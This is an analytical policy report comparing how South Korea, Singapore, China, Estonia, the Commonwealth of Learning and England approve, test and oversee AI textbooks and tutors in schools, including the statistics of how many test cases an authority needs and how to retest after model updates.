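The AI textbooks launched in March 2025 for English and mathematics in the third and fourth grades, and for English, mathematics and computer science in middle and high schools. Estimates of school adoption vary. Kang's data show 37% adoption in the first semester, while Choi gives about 30%. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that 28.6% to 29.1% of elementary schools used them in English and mathematics, and 23.8% to 26.9% of middle schools. Some of these figures probably count any school with at least one AI textbook, while others count each subject separately.

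Pupils, parents and teachers complained of factual errors, privacy risks, more screen time and a heavier workload. A high school pupil on Jeju Island told Rest of World that technical problems had delayed every class and that the lessons did not match the pupil's level, although tailoring lessons to each pupil was supposed to justify the whole programme. Lee Hyun-joon, a mathematics teacher, found it hard to monitor pupils' progress with the books and thought they had been "hastily put together". But Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher, found that the books saved time and helped struggling pupils.

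Rest of World doesn't report the number of errors or the amount of extra work, and four months would have been too short to learn much about pupils' attainment. So we know that many users were unhappy, but not whether an AI textbook contained more mistakes than the printed book used alongside it.

### The August 2025 law

The programme had meanwhile lost political support. It was a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidential election that June, had promised to rescind it.

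On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly narrowed the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. Lee's Democratic Party passed the change alone. It had passed a similar bill under Yoon's government, but the acting president vetoed it. AI textbooks became ordinary teaching material as soon as the government promulgated the new law, and the ministry suspended the review of further titles.

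Schools could still use the products, but adoption fell to 19% in the semester that began in September, with 2,095 schools signed on, about half as many as before. A computer science teacher told Choi that without textbook status, schools would no longer get the funding, which made it "almost impossible" to use the books. Some schools may have dropped them for lack of money rather than out of dislike.

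By then the government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) on the programme, including devices and teacher training, and the publishers had spent about 800 billion won.

### The position in 2026

The publishers have challenged the government in court, so far without success. On 23 July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a suit by Chunjae and YBM against the decision to make adoption voluntary, and the publishers are considering an appeal, as 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026) reports. Three weeks later the same court dismissed Chunjae's case over the official fee for the textbooks, according to 박 (2026), in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*. The court did not rule on the merits in either case, so it remains undecided what a state owes to companies that invested relying on its approval rules.

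Several publishers have cut staff. *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper *Electronic Times*, reports that Visang Education spent 37.3% less on research in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media 66% less. Sales and operating profits rose at both companies, so the collapse that publishers warned of in 2025 has not happened to all of them. Some of the fall in research spending may reflect the end of a one-off development project. The article also finds no new government policy for the industry, and the ministry's last plan for it dates from September 2023.

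The ministry has turned to schools instead. It runs 2,090 "lead schools" for the use of AI and digital tools this year (황, 2026, *최은옥 차관, 디지털미디어고 방문…AI 교육 현장 목소리 듣는다*). It is also supporting new textbooks that teach about AI rather than use it. Serving teachers will write them for 16 subjects, for use in classes from March 2028 (교육부, 2026, *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다*). The writers met for training in August 2026, which leaves them about 18 months, no more than developers had in total for the AI textbooks. But the new books can take the lighter recognition route, and they contain no software that has to work for a whole class at once.

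### The defence

The publishers deny most of the charges. They told Rest of World that they had followed the country's security rules and stored no personal data. Kim Jong-hee of Dong-A Publishing argued that familiar devices keep pupils focused, and that the software helps pupils who are behind, are not confident in Korean or live in rural areas. Kim thought the issue became "overly politicised".

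The Korea Textbook Association and the publishers also ran a survey, which is about as partial as the union's. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reports that more than 75% of teachers who actively used the AI textbooks considered them useful. Non-users were more than twice as likely to worry about literacy and concentration. Using the books may have eased those worries, as the publishers can argue, but teachers who worried about concentration would also have been the least likely to adopt them.

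The former government defended the programme on grounds of equality. Lee Ju-ho said that it would enliven lessons and prevent pupils from dropping out. When some regions adopted the books and others did not, he blamed the opposition for the unequal access that would result. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* is similarly favourable, and describes the new classroom as both teacher-led and AI-enabled. The programme was designed to work that way, but the complaints about training suggest that many teachers did not feel ready to lead such a classroom.

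### Approval, speed or politics?

One explanation is that authorisation was the wrong way to control these tools, because a review designed for fixed pages cannot check how software responds to each pupil. This is probably true. Users reported that the software misjudged pupils' levels and stalled when thirty children logged in at once, among other faults, and a panel that reads pages will not discover such problems. But South Korea did not test authorisation fairly, because reviewers had less than the nine months allowed for a printed book.

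The evidence that haste caused the failure is stronger. Kim Cha-myung, who liked the books, still thinks the programme failed "because everything was rushed" and that the government should have tested them first and then introduced them gradually. Lee Hyun-joon, who disliked them, also blamed haste, and state auditors found that the technical standards came late. A shortage of equipment is a less likely cause. Yi and colleagues put the number of devices at 0.85 per pupil in 2025, up from about 0.33 in 2022, and wireless networks had reached more than 23,000 schools.

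Haste cannot explain the regional differences in adoption, though, because all regions had the same books and the same timetable. In Daegu, where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, 98% of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject. The figure was 12% in Gwangju, 9% in South Jeolla and 8% in Sejong, all more liberal. Four regions are a small sample, and an enthusiastic education office could have raised adoption in Daegu regardless of voters' views. Even so, software quality seems unlikely to explain much of the gap of 90 percentage points between Daegu and Sejong.

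Politics also determined when and how the programme ended. The Assembly changed the definition of a textbook, which removed good and bad products alike. A government that liked the idea but not the products could have extended the trial or sent the books back for a longer review. But the doubts began before the political crisis. The parents' petition, the superintendents' letter and the ministry's own cuts to the plan all came before martial law.

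Haste therefore best explains why so few teachers defended the AI textbooks, and politics best explains why the books lost their textbook status that summer. Authorisation made that loss more damaging, because funding and, until January 2025, the obligation to adopt the books depended on textbook status. A ministry that wants to check AI products in advance would do better to separate the quality check from the duty to buy. It could then withdraw a poor product, or approve a promising one for a trial, without the whole market depending on the decision.

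### Singapore's platform and age limits

Singapore still approves textbooks before schools use them, but it did not try to fit AI into that system. The ministry builds AI tools into the Student Learning Space, the online platform that it provides to schools, and controls who may use them and when. The education minister explained the arrangement to parliament in Singapore's Ministry of Education's *AI usage in schools* (2026):

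- In Primary 1 to 3, pupils learn what AI is, but schools set no work that requires them to use it.
- In Primary 4 to 6, from about age ten, pupils use AI tools in school only if the tools are specifically designed for education, and only under a teacher's supervision.
- Some secondary schools set tasks that allow AI, and pupils must state where they used it and cite their sources.

The ministry chose Primary 4 because by then most children can read, write and calculate, and have begun to plan their work and judge their own thinking. It aims to keep AI out of the years when cognitive offloading (letting a tool do the thinking that a task was meant to exercise) would do the most damage. The exact year is a matter of judgement. The reply mentions research on children's development, but no trial that compares starting at 10 with starting at 9 or 12.

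In an English lesson, for example, Primary 4 pupils can use the platform's Learning Assistant to improve a composition. The teacher supplies the prompts, and the assistant comments on each child's draft and suggests ways to show a character's feelings through actions. If pupils go off topic or ask for the answer, it directs them back to the task. The minister and colleagues tried and failed to distract it with questions about the school canteen. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replace a systematic test, because pupils have months to find ways around the tool and share them.

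The ministry controls the platform, which gives it powers that South Korea's ministry never had. It can correct a fault in every school at once, without going through a publisher or seeking a new authorisation. But it does not control the external AI models that power the tools, and a change in one could alter how the assistant behaves. Data from pupils' use is anonymised, and the models' suppliers may not train on it. Because the ministry both supplies and oversees the tools, it needs no outside approval before releasing a new one to pupils.

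Commercial tools get a lighter check. Schools that use them must make sure that pupils enter no personal information and that the tool complies with data rules. One member of parliament asked how the ministry monitors compliance and whether parents have to consent. The reply describes how schools inform parents but answers neither question. It also mentions no check on whether a commercial tool fits the curriculum.

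Singapore does not yet know how early use of AI affects children. A long-term national study of child development will start collecting data on AI use in 2027, and the ministry is already running shorter studies with schools. It can change its policy easily because no publisher has a guaranteed market. Moving the starting age from Primary 4 to Primary 6, for example, would require new instructions to schools and some new settings on the platform.

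### China's limits by school stage

China also sets limits by age, but its school system is much larger and local authorities decide the details. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), written by one of its advisory committees, distinguishes three stages. Primary pupils should not use open-ended generation on their own, but teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 may do a moderate amount of analysis of the logic of AI output. From grade 10, pupils may use the technology and explore how it works.

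A ten-year-old in China could therefore watch a teacher put an AI explanation of 2/3 + 1/6 on the board, but should not open a chatbot alone to ask for another. The wording is ambiguous, because the same guide recommends picture-book tools in which younger children talk with virtual characters and does not explain when such a conversation becomes open-ended.

Under the guide, local education departments are to keep a "whitelist" of generative AI tools that schools may use. As in South Korea, tools must be approved before use, but a whitelist can change at any time and does not oblige any school to buy a product. Its weakness is that the guide sets no common criteria for inclusion, so one city could accept a tool that another rejects.

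Teachers also have firm rules. They may draft lessons with AI but should adapt the results to their pupils. They must not let AI replace their teaching, use it to answer pupils' questions directly, or enter exam questions or personal data into AI tools. They should also avoid using AI output directly to judge pupils.

A year later the government's emphasis had changed. In April 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Education and four other state bodies issued the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, which sets goals for 2030. The state will develop its own large models for the different stages of education, partly so that localities don't each pay to build the same thing. It will also assess educational AI agents and put the best of them on its national platforms. The plan promotes automated grading, question answering and tutoring, including several tasks that the 2025 guide tells teachers not to hand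 over to AI.

The two documents may be compatible. A teacher who pastes a pupil's question into a general chatbot may be using a tool that nobody has reviewed, whereas tutors under the plan would be built on models that have passed a security review. The 2025 guide also allows AI "digital teachers" in areas that lack human ones, provided they refer difficult cases to a person. But neither document states this interpretation explicitly, so a head teacher could reasonably hesitate to let pupils use an AI tutor.

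The plan calls for security standards, assessment and registration of AI tools, technical monitoring and an emergency response. It requires generated content to be "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". This political and moral test is broader than curriculum alignment, and an AI tutor could pass it while teaching Year 6 fractions to younger pupils. The plan gives no criteria, deadlines or sample sizes for the reviews, so it is too early to compare them with South Korea's three months.

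### Estonia's contract

Estonia, by contrast, has given older pupils general chatbots. Its AI Leap programme licenses them for upper secondary schools and trains the teachers. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the late 1990s. The programme began in September 2025 with plans to include about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, and to add vocational schools later. OpenAI was the first supplier to sign up.

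A small country with a national contract can negotiate over data, price and settings, which a single school could hardly do. It can also replace a supplier without changing the law, although EU law limits what any supplier may offer. It cannot easily get a chatbot that fits its curriculum, because the company designed the product for customers all over the world. Estonia leaves most of the work of fitting the chatbot to the curriculum to teachers, which is why training takes up so much of the programme. The approach is based on the assumption that pupils of 16 will use chatbots anyway, and that they will learn better habits with a teacher than without one.

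It is harder to establish whether they do. The numbers of licences and trained teachers measure the programme's reach, not what pupils learn. When whole year groups get access together, few similar pupils remain without it for comparison. The later start for vocational schools allows a comparison, but their pupils differ from those in general schools in many other ways. Estonia could learn more by randomly choosing some schools to get a new setting or a new kind of training first.

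### Few teachers and weak connections

All these arrangements depend on a working internet connection, and most also depend on a teacher in the room. The Commonwealth of Learning designed its 2026 template for countries where classrooms often have neither. A pilot can start with one server at a ministry or public university, free software and the devices that schools already own. Schools keep approved material on local machines, work offline and exchange updates when they can connect.

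The template requires a person to approve anything meant for learners, and the software enforces this. It blocks release of the material, even a teacher's own planning draft, until a teacher approves it and so takes professional responsibility for it. The same rule covers sensitive topics. If officials can't decide how risky a task is, they must choose the stricter treatment.

Approval takes up the time of teachers, who are in short supply. If an AI tutor answered each of 40 pupils 15 times in a lesson, their teacher would have to approve 600 replies. A worksheet with 15 questions needs one approval for the whole class, and other schools could use it too, since systems should be able to export and import approved material under the template. The rules therefore favour material that someone checks once and many pupils use, which is much more like a textbook than a tutor. This may still be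 the better option for a school where one teacher takes several grades.

Privacy rules narrow the choice further. The template recommends small models on national servers for routine work, and a stronger commercial model abroad only for difficult tasks. By default, pupils' writing may not leave the country, nor may combinations of details that could identify a child in a small school, such as the school's name, the grade and an unusual characteristic. Feedback on a pupil's essay is one of the harder tasks for a language model, but under these rules the weaker model would have to do it. A ministry could relax the rule, but would first have to define which data may go abroad, how to remove personal details, and what the company must do with the data it receives.

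The Commonwealth of Learning offers this template for discussion, and countries may adopt as much of it as they like. It expects teachers to need sustained training as "AI editors" before a pilot can grow into a national system. The template includes no results from a country that has adopted the whole design, so the workload is still a calculated estimate.

### Who approves what

| System | Who approves | What is approved | What the teacher may change |
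|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, until August 2025 | National review panels and the ministry's technology agency | Each AI textbook, before schools use it | The lesson around the book, but not the authorised content |
| South Korea, since August 2025 | Each school | Whether to use and pay for a product | The lesson, and whether to use the product in it |
| Singapore | The ministry for its own tools; schools check data use for commercial ones | Tools on the state platform and the age at which pupils may use them | The prompts, the task and when pupils use the tool |
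| China | Local education departments; national security review planned | Tools on local whitelists; in future, education models as well | Any AI draft, but the teacher may not hand over teaching to AI |
| Estonia | The national programme | Suppliers and contract terms | How pupils use the chatbot in lessons |
| Commonwealth of Learning template | A teacher, within ministry rules | Each item meant for learners, before release | Everything, including whether to release it |

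## How can an authority vet a system whose answers are not written in advance?

An authority that cannot read an AI tutor's replies before pupils do can still examine the library the tutor draws on, the tutor's responses to test questions, the supplier's working practices, and the results of trials in schools. England is attempting all four. It already has a library and published standards. Its benchmarks, certification scheme and trials are unfinished, although the government wants AI tutors to be available nationally by the end of 2027.

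### What each check leaves out

A library of written explanations is the easiest to approve, because subject specialists can read it as they would a textbook. They can confirm that its explanation of 2/3 + 1/6 is correct and suits Year 5, but reading it won't show whether the software will find that passage when a child types "why isnt it 3/9", or whether the model will follow it. If the library doesn't cover a question, the tutor may still answer from what the model learned in training.

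Test cases get closer to what pupils will see. Testers send the tutor the message about 3/9, perhaps several times, and score each reply against written criteria, such as whether it finds the mistake and uses a method the class knows. But testers can only try the questions they think of, and they tend to write clear messages about one topic, whereas children misspell words, change the subject and carry on for thirty messages. A supplier that knows the questions can also adjust its product to pass the test without otherwise improving it.

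An authority can also ask whether the supplier assesses risks, tests new versions, keeps logs and deals with complaints. These checks are cheap and remain partly useful after the model changes, since a supplier with good procedures should catch a bad update itself. But such a supplier can still make a tutor that explains fractions badly.

Only a trial can establish whether pupils learn more with an AI tutor. It needs a comparison group, preferably chosen at random, and probably several months. The main result is an average, so a tutor could help most of a year group and badly confuse one pupil in fifty without this showing in the result. The result also applies only to the version those pupils used.

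### The AI Content Store

England's shared library is the AI Content Store, a government collection of teaching materials for companies that build AI tools. The government opened it more widely in April 2026, according to the press release *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. Developers get "exploratory access" to publicly available materials, which they can use to build, test and evaluate products.

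A good library clearly helps, and it saves each company from assembling its own collection. But in the government trial that Oak's researchers cited in 2024, about one answer in twelve was still wrong when the model used the library. Newer models would probably do better with or without it.

However, the store does not amount to approval. The April announcement offers companies access to the store without requiring them to build on it, and someone will have to match the store's materials to the new curriculum.

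### The product safety standards

The main instrument so far is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which lists what AI products should do to count as safe for schools and colleges. The department published the first version in January 2025 and the current one on 19 January 2026. In between, it interviewed experts, reviewed research and held discussions with more than 1,000 pupils in schools, according to the slides *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

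The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools may use them when choosing a product. If a supplier rents its model from a larger company, it remains responsible for making sure that the model meets the standards that apply to it. The standards cover 13 areas:

| Areas | Products covered | An example of what the department expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose; educational use cases | All | The supplier states the ages and subjects the product is for |
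| Security; privacy and data protection; intellectual property | All | Pupils' work does not train commercial models without permission |
| Design and testing; governance | All | The supplier assesses risks and has a formal complaints procedure |
| Manipulation | All | The product does not flatter users or try to prolong their use |
| Filtering; monitoring and reporting | Those that pupils use | The product alerts staff when a pupil tries to reach harmful content |
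| Cognitive development; emotional and social development; mental health | Those that pupils use | The product gives hints before solutions and has time limits that pupils cannot bypass |

A lesson assistant that only teachers use therefore has to meet the standards in eight areas, and an AI tutor in all 13. It is less clear which standards apply to marking tools. The department's list of products covered by the filtering rules does not include them, even though some send comments directly to pupils. But the list is not exhaustive, so a cautious supplier would apply the rules anyway.

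The standards contain very little about whether a product's answers are right. Suppliers should not exaggerate what their tools can do, and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Products should perform consistently as intended and not mislead users or express unjustified confidence. The department sets no maximum error rate and does not require suppliers to check answers against a source. The curriculum comes up only in passing, for example in a sample phrase a chatbot could use instead of "I think". A tutor that taught every Year 5 pupil the Year 6 method for 1/2 + 1/3 could probably meet the standards in all 13 areas.

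This emphasis is defensible for a safety document, since encouraging a distressed child to keep a secret is far worse than introducing fractions at the wrong time. But schools may well read "meets the government's standards" as a judgement on the teaching too.

Some requirements are also easier to check than others. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a time limit works. Deciding whether a supplier has done "sufficient testing" is much harder, because the department specifies no number of tests, pass mark or method. The department is working with the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* project to clarify what the standards mean in practice. The project invites people to send in imagined products and conversations that illustrate the standards.

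### Who checks compliance

At present, suppliers mostly check their own systems. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about AI features built into platforms such as Google's. The education minister Olivia Bailey replied that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply with the standards and was considering a consultation on certification (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). Other bodies enforce overlapping laws, chiefly on data protection and online safety, but those laws do not cover the quality of a tutor's explanations.

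Suppliers quickly declared that they complied. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which says it serves more than 380,000 educators, published a table explaining how it met each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department to develop the standards. Oak went further and claimed to exceed them (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*). Both may well be right about their products, but a school that compares such declarations learns mainly how well each supplier writes them, and little about how well its product meets the standards.

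When the update appeared, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new standards. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten educational technology platforms in 2025 and 2026, has told Parliament that oversight based on documents does not test whether systems "operate safely in real-world conditions". It wants independent auditors to examine how the systems behave. The institute has an interest in this recommendation because it carries out such audits itself. Its criticism is still sound, since a document can accurately describe a filter that misses common misspellings.

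### The proposed certificate

The government now plans to replace self-declaration with an official certificate. Kenney's *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (2026) reported the idea on 8 October, when it was still unclear whether companies would have to take part. On 3 November the education minister Paul Waugh warned of a "Wild West" in educational technology and said the government was working on a code of practice, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026).

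A week later the Department for Education opened a consultation on the scheme. The department would run the scheme itself and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The idea followed a report by the data protection regulator that found recurring gaps in companies' compliance. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools as well as products such as school record systems and filtering software, and companies would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children" (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*).

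A school that sees the certificate on an AI tutor will therefore know that the product has met the safety requirements, but not how often it gets the mathematics wrong. A separate project addresses whether products work. In January 2025 the department and the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, began piloting an EdTech Evidence Board. *AI in education*, a government progress page, describes the board as a way to build evidence on products that "work well". Schools would be better served if they could see both judgements together.

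The decision to run the scheme in-house also deserves more debate than it has had. The department is promoting AI tutors, helping to develop them and planning to certify them. The plans announced so far include no outside supervisor for the certificate, a role Ofqual has for the Year 6 tests. The department could cheaply reduce the problem by publishing the results for every product it tests, including those that fail.

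### National benchmarks

The government is also developing benchmarks to check that AI tools are accurate, safe and suitable for pupils' ages. The Incubator for AI, a government technology unit, is working with hundreds of teachers, who write example classroom interactions and criteria for scoring the replies. These benchmarks could fill the gap that the safety standards leave, because they are supposed to cover accuracy and alignment with the curriculum.

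According to *AI Classroom Tutors*, the benchmarks will establish whether "the technology powering AI tools" meets minimum standards before schools try it, but at this stage they are not meant to help schools decide which tools suit them. A test of the underlying model also misses much of what a supplier adds. In Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*, Libby Hills, a former head teacher who founded Ed Technical, contrasts a relabelled, lightly adapted ChatGPT with a product whose makers have worked hard on its teaching. If both products used the same model, a benchmark of that model would give them the same score.

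In July 2026 the government still described the benchmarks as in the "discovery" phase. It had set up a taskforce of experts in teaching, safety and AI to run the work but had released no scores, and none seem to have appeared since. In August, Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reported a contract that appears to be for a different project, in which a consultancy will write standards for how teachers use AI.

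### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose testers put 1,000 questions to an AI tutor and find no bad replies. If the true rate of bad replies is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of tests passed without a failure, gives almost the same answer.

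Even a rate of 0.3% would produce many bad replies in a national programme. The government hopes that AI tutors will support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. If each pupil had 20 exchanges with a tutor, perhaps one evening's homework, there would be up to 9 million exchanges and 27,000 bad replies.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Most bad replies to expect in 9 million exchanges |
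|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 270,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,700 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 270 |

These figures are upper limits, and an excellent tutor might produce hardly any bad replies. But the authority could not tell that tutor from a worse one with only 1,000 tests.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are independent and representative. A thousand versions of 2/3 + 1/6 with different numbers amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests, because a tutor that handles one will usually handle the rest. If the set contains no long conversations, testers learn nothing about how the tutor behaves at the thirtieth message. Testers can also look for faults deliberately, for instance by trying to talk the tutor out of its rules. This finds faults much faster, but the resulting failure rate is no longer an estimate of how often ordinary pupils would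 encounter them.

The scorers can make mistakes too. If they miss half of all bad replies, then even after a clean result on 1,000 questions, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 54,000 bad replies. Careful scoring is also slow. At two minutes per reply, one person would need about 333 hours, or some nine working weeks, to score 10,000 replies. An AI judge is faster, but the one Oak built on a 2024 model seldom matched teachers' scores. Today's models may judge better, but a ministry would need to compare their scores with teachers' scores before relying on them.

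The number of tests an authority needs depends on the kind of bad reply it is testing for. A teacher might accept 27,000 clumsy explanations of fractions across the country, since human tutors give many of those too, but nobody should accept that many replies that ignore a child's mention of self-harm. An authority therefore needs a separate set of questions and a separate pass mark for each kind of failure, and by far the largest set should be for rare but serious failures.

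### The Pioneers Programme

The government set up the AI Tutoring Tools Pioneers Programme to develop the AI tutors it promised in January 2026. The programme pays eight suppliers £300,000 each to develop tools for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) in English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* lists the suppliers as Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity Tech. It puts the total at £2.88 million, or £360,000 each, and the extra £60,000 is probably value added tax at 20%. Some accounts, including Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, count six companies, but the government's page lists eight.

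Each company works with partner schools and revises its tool based on what they find. The tools must fit the national curriculum and meet the product safety standards. Companies had to explain in their bids how their tools would help disadvantaged pupils. The programme will examine how the tools can connect to lesson content and how they can share information about pupils' progress without exposing personal data.

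The main purpose of the contracts is to produce a "high-quality, all-encompassing standard" for AI tutors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says this is needed because no product on the market meets the full specification and the public can see little of the research behind existing products. The contracts do not approve or buy any tutor. The official record, DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, classes them as research and development and leaves any purchase to a later procurement.

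The government will own this standard and share it, along with other findings from the programme, through a "Reading Room" in the AI Content Store. The companies keep the rights to the tools they build. This arrangement seems reasonable, because competitors can read the standard without paying for the research again. But the eight companies will have spent months working with schools and helping to shape the standard, and newcomers cannot gain that experience by reading it. DSIT also accepted bids only from suppliers with an existing product and a record of delivering at scale, so small developers had little chance of joining.

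No data on learning gains or error rates from the Pioneers seem to have been available by early December 2026. The government plans to measure the effect on pupils in school trials, including through its EdTech Testbed, which is part of an effort costing up to £23 million to test AI and other technology in schools. The suppliers will also report on their own impact at the end of the pilot. Their reports may show how schools used the tools, but only an independent trial should be used to judge whether pupils learned more.

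There is little time for a trial. One that started in September 2026 and lasted a full school year would end in July 2027, about five months before the tools are due to be available nationally. Companies were still designing their products with schools in the summer of 2026, so a tutor might change considerably during the trial. South Korea's AI textbooks had a similarly tight schedule, although England has not committed to making any school use its tools.

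### Objections to the plan

Teachers are sceptical of the AI tutoring policy. In a 2026 survey by the National Education Union, 14% of members in English state schools supported it, 49% disagreed with it and 36% had no opinion. Members who answer a union survey may hold stronger views than other teachers. Opponents believed that disadvantaged pupils need help from a person, and worried that the policy was a way to avoid giving schools more money. The union's general secretary, Daniel Kebede, wants AI regulated so that schools have tools that "don't undermine learning". An open letter that Hiemstra (2026) shared in September called for a pause in the rollout.

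Human tutors object mainly to the lack of supervision. Carl Morris, vice-president of the Tutors' Association, points out that children may use a product without a teacher present even if teachers helped design it. The association wants smaller tests before a national rollout and asked the government to involve tutors, because the software imitates their work.

Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee in reply to such concerns that the tutors would complement teaching rather than replace it, mostly outside lessons, for example as homework support. She called the early evidence "quite promising" and promised a careful evaluation: "If it does not work, we will not do it". This is the right commitment, but the government has said that schools will test the tools under teacher supervision. If pupils then use them mostly at home, the trials will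 have measured a safer and probably more productive use than the real one.

Researchers doubt the evidence for the promised benefits. The government points to findings that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months, but the tutors in those studies were adults. Becky Francis, who heads the Education Endowment Foundation, says the evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). Tuition in the earlier studies worked best in sessions of about half an hour, three to five times a week for up to ten weeks, or at most 25 hours in total. Pupils left to themselves with a chatbot may not keep to such a timetable. In June 2026 the foundation opened a £2.5 million fund for research on how AI affects learning, including whether pupils now hand over their thinking to it (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI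 tools are affecting learning*).

*Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)* argues that AI has to meet a lower standard of evidence than other changes in schools, which usually go through rigorous pilots first. This argument applies more to the general chatbots that pupils already use than to the Pioneers, whose tools are supposed to go through trials. But the concern it raises about long-term effects applies to both, since no trial that ends in 2027 can follow a child for several years.

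Other critics think the government is asking the wrong question. Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* summarises a critique by researchers who argue that the programme lets companies shape the future of AI in schools while leaving out wider public debate. Leaton Gray (2026) argues in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* that better evidence about interventions does not by itself overcome disadvantage. In 2024–25, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5 in both English and mathematics at GCSE, compared with 52.8% of other pupils. A tutor that helped both groups equally could do well in a trial and leave this gap unchanged. The trials therefore need to report results for disadvantaged pupils separately and include enough of them for those results to be reliable.

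### When the model changes

Results from tests and trials apply to a particular version of the product, and they prove little about a later version that uses a different model. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may be better on average and still fail on questions that the old one answered well. It may also respond differently to the supplier's hidden instructions, for instance by giving full solutions where the old model gave hints.

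The product safety standards require suppliers to test new versions "sufficiently" before release. But the supplier decides what is sufficient, and the standards do not require it to send anyone the results. A small test can easily miss a real decline. If an update doubled the rate of bad replies from 0.1% to 0.2%, there would be 9,000 more bad replies in 9 million exchanges. The worse version would still have about a one in seven chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and it would take roughly 20,000 tests of each version to detect the difference reliably.

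Full retesting after every change would be impractical, and might even be harmful if it delayed an urgent security fix. The amount of testing could depend on what has changed:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any reply, including those that used to be right | All cases on both versions, several times each, plus new cases |
| Hidden instructions | The amount of help, the tone, refusals | A broad sample of cases and some long conversations |
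| Library or search settings | Passages from the wrong year, or outdated methods | The topics affected and those closely related to them |
| Safety filter | Harmful replies get through, or the filter blocks ordinary questions | All safety cases and a sample of ordinary schoolwork |
| National curriculum | Correct explanations at the wrong stage | The library's labels and all curriculum cases |

Testers should run the complete product, with its library and filters, even if only the model has changed, because a fault may lie in how the parts work together. The authority should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. For a major update, it also makes sense to start with a few schools, where staff know they have a new version and can report problems before other schools get it.

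All of this depends on a record of versions. The record would need to identify the exact model, not just its brand name, since a company can change a model without renaming it. It would also need to include the hidden instructions, the library, the search and filter settings, the test results, and the date each school received each version. Each stored conversation should carry the version number. The department already expects products to log what pupils type and what the system replies, but its logging list does not include the version. Without it, an investigator who found a bad explanation of 2/3 + 1/6 in March could not tell whether the tutor pupils were using in May would still give it.

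A certificate could use the same record. It would name the approved version and list the changes that require a new check, and the supplier would have to notify the department before making any of them. The supplier may not always control when the model changes, because the company that owns it can retire an old version and force an update. Contracts would have to guarantee enough notice for retesting, or allow the school to switch the tutor off until the retesting is finished.

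## What does teacher review of AI-made lessons and quizzes catch?

In teacher review, a teacher checks a lesson assistant's output, such as a worksheet or quiz, before pupils see it, and can accept, change or reject it. Nobody can check an AI tutor's replies in advance this way. Several of the arrangements described so far, including Aila's safeguards and the Commonwealth of Learning's template, depend on teacher review. Researchers have measured how long it takes and how much reviewers change. They know much less about what share of the faults reviewers find, because that requires knowing how many faults there were.

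### Five checks

Reviewing a quiz involves at least five checks, and they call for different knowledge. In the Year 5 fractions quiz, the faults might look like this:

| Check | Example of a fault | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | An explanation says that the fraction with the larger denominator is always smaller | Subject knowledge |
| Answer key | 5/6 and 10/12 are both among the options for 2/3 + 1/6, but the key accepts only one | Subject knowledge, and time to work every question |
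| Level | 7/16 + 5/96 | Subject knowledge and experience of the age group |
| Fit with earlier lessons | 1/2 + 1/3, before the class has learned to find a common denominator | Knowledge of what this class has covered |
| Suitability for the class | Long word problems for pupils who are still learning English | Knowledge of these pupils |

A specialist who has never met the class can do the first two checks once, on behalf of all the schools that use the quiz. Only someone at the school can do the last two. A specialist can check the level only roughly, because a curriculum gives a guide by age but a class may be ahead of it or behind.

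Teachers are probably most likely to skip checking the answer key. They can spot an unsuitable topic at a glance, but the only sure way to find a wrong answer is to work through the question. Primary teachers also usually teach nearly every subject and know some better than others, so a teacher may spot a false statement about fractions at once but miss one about electric circuits.

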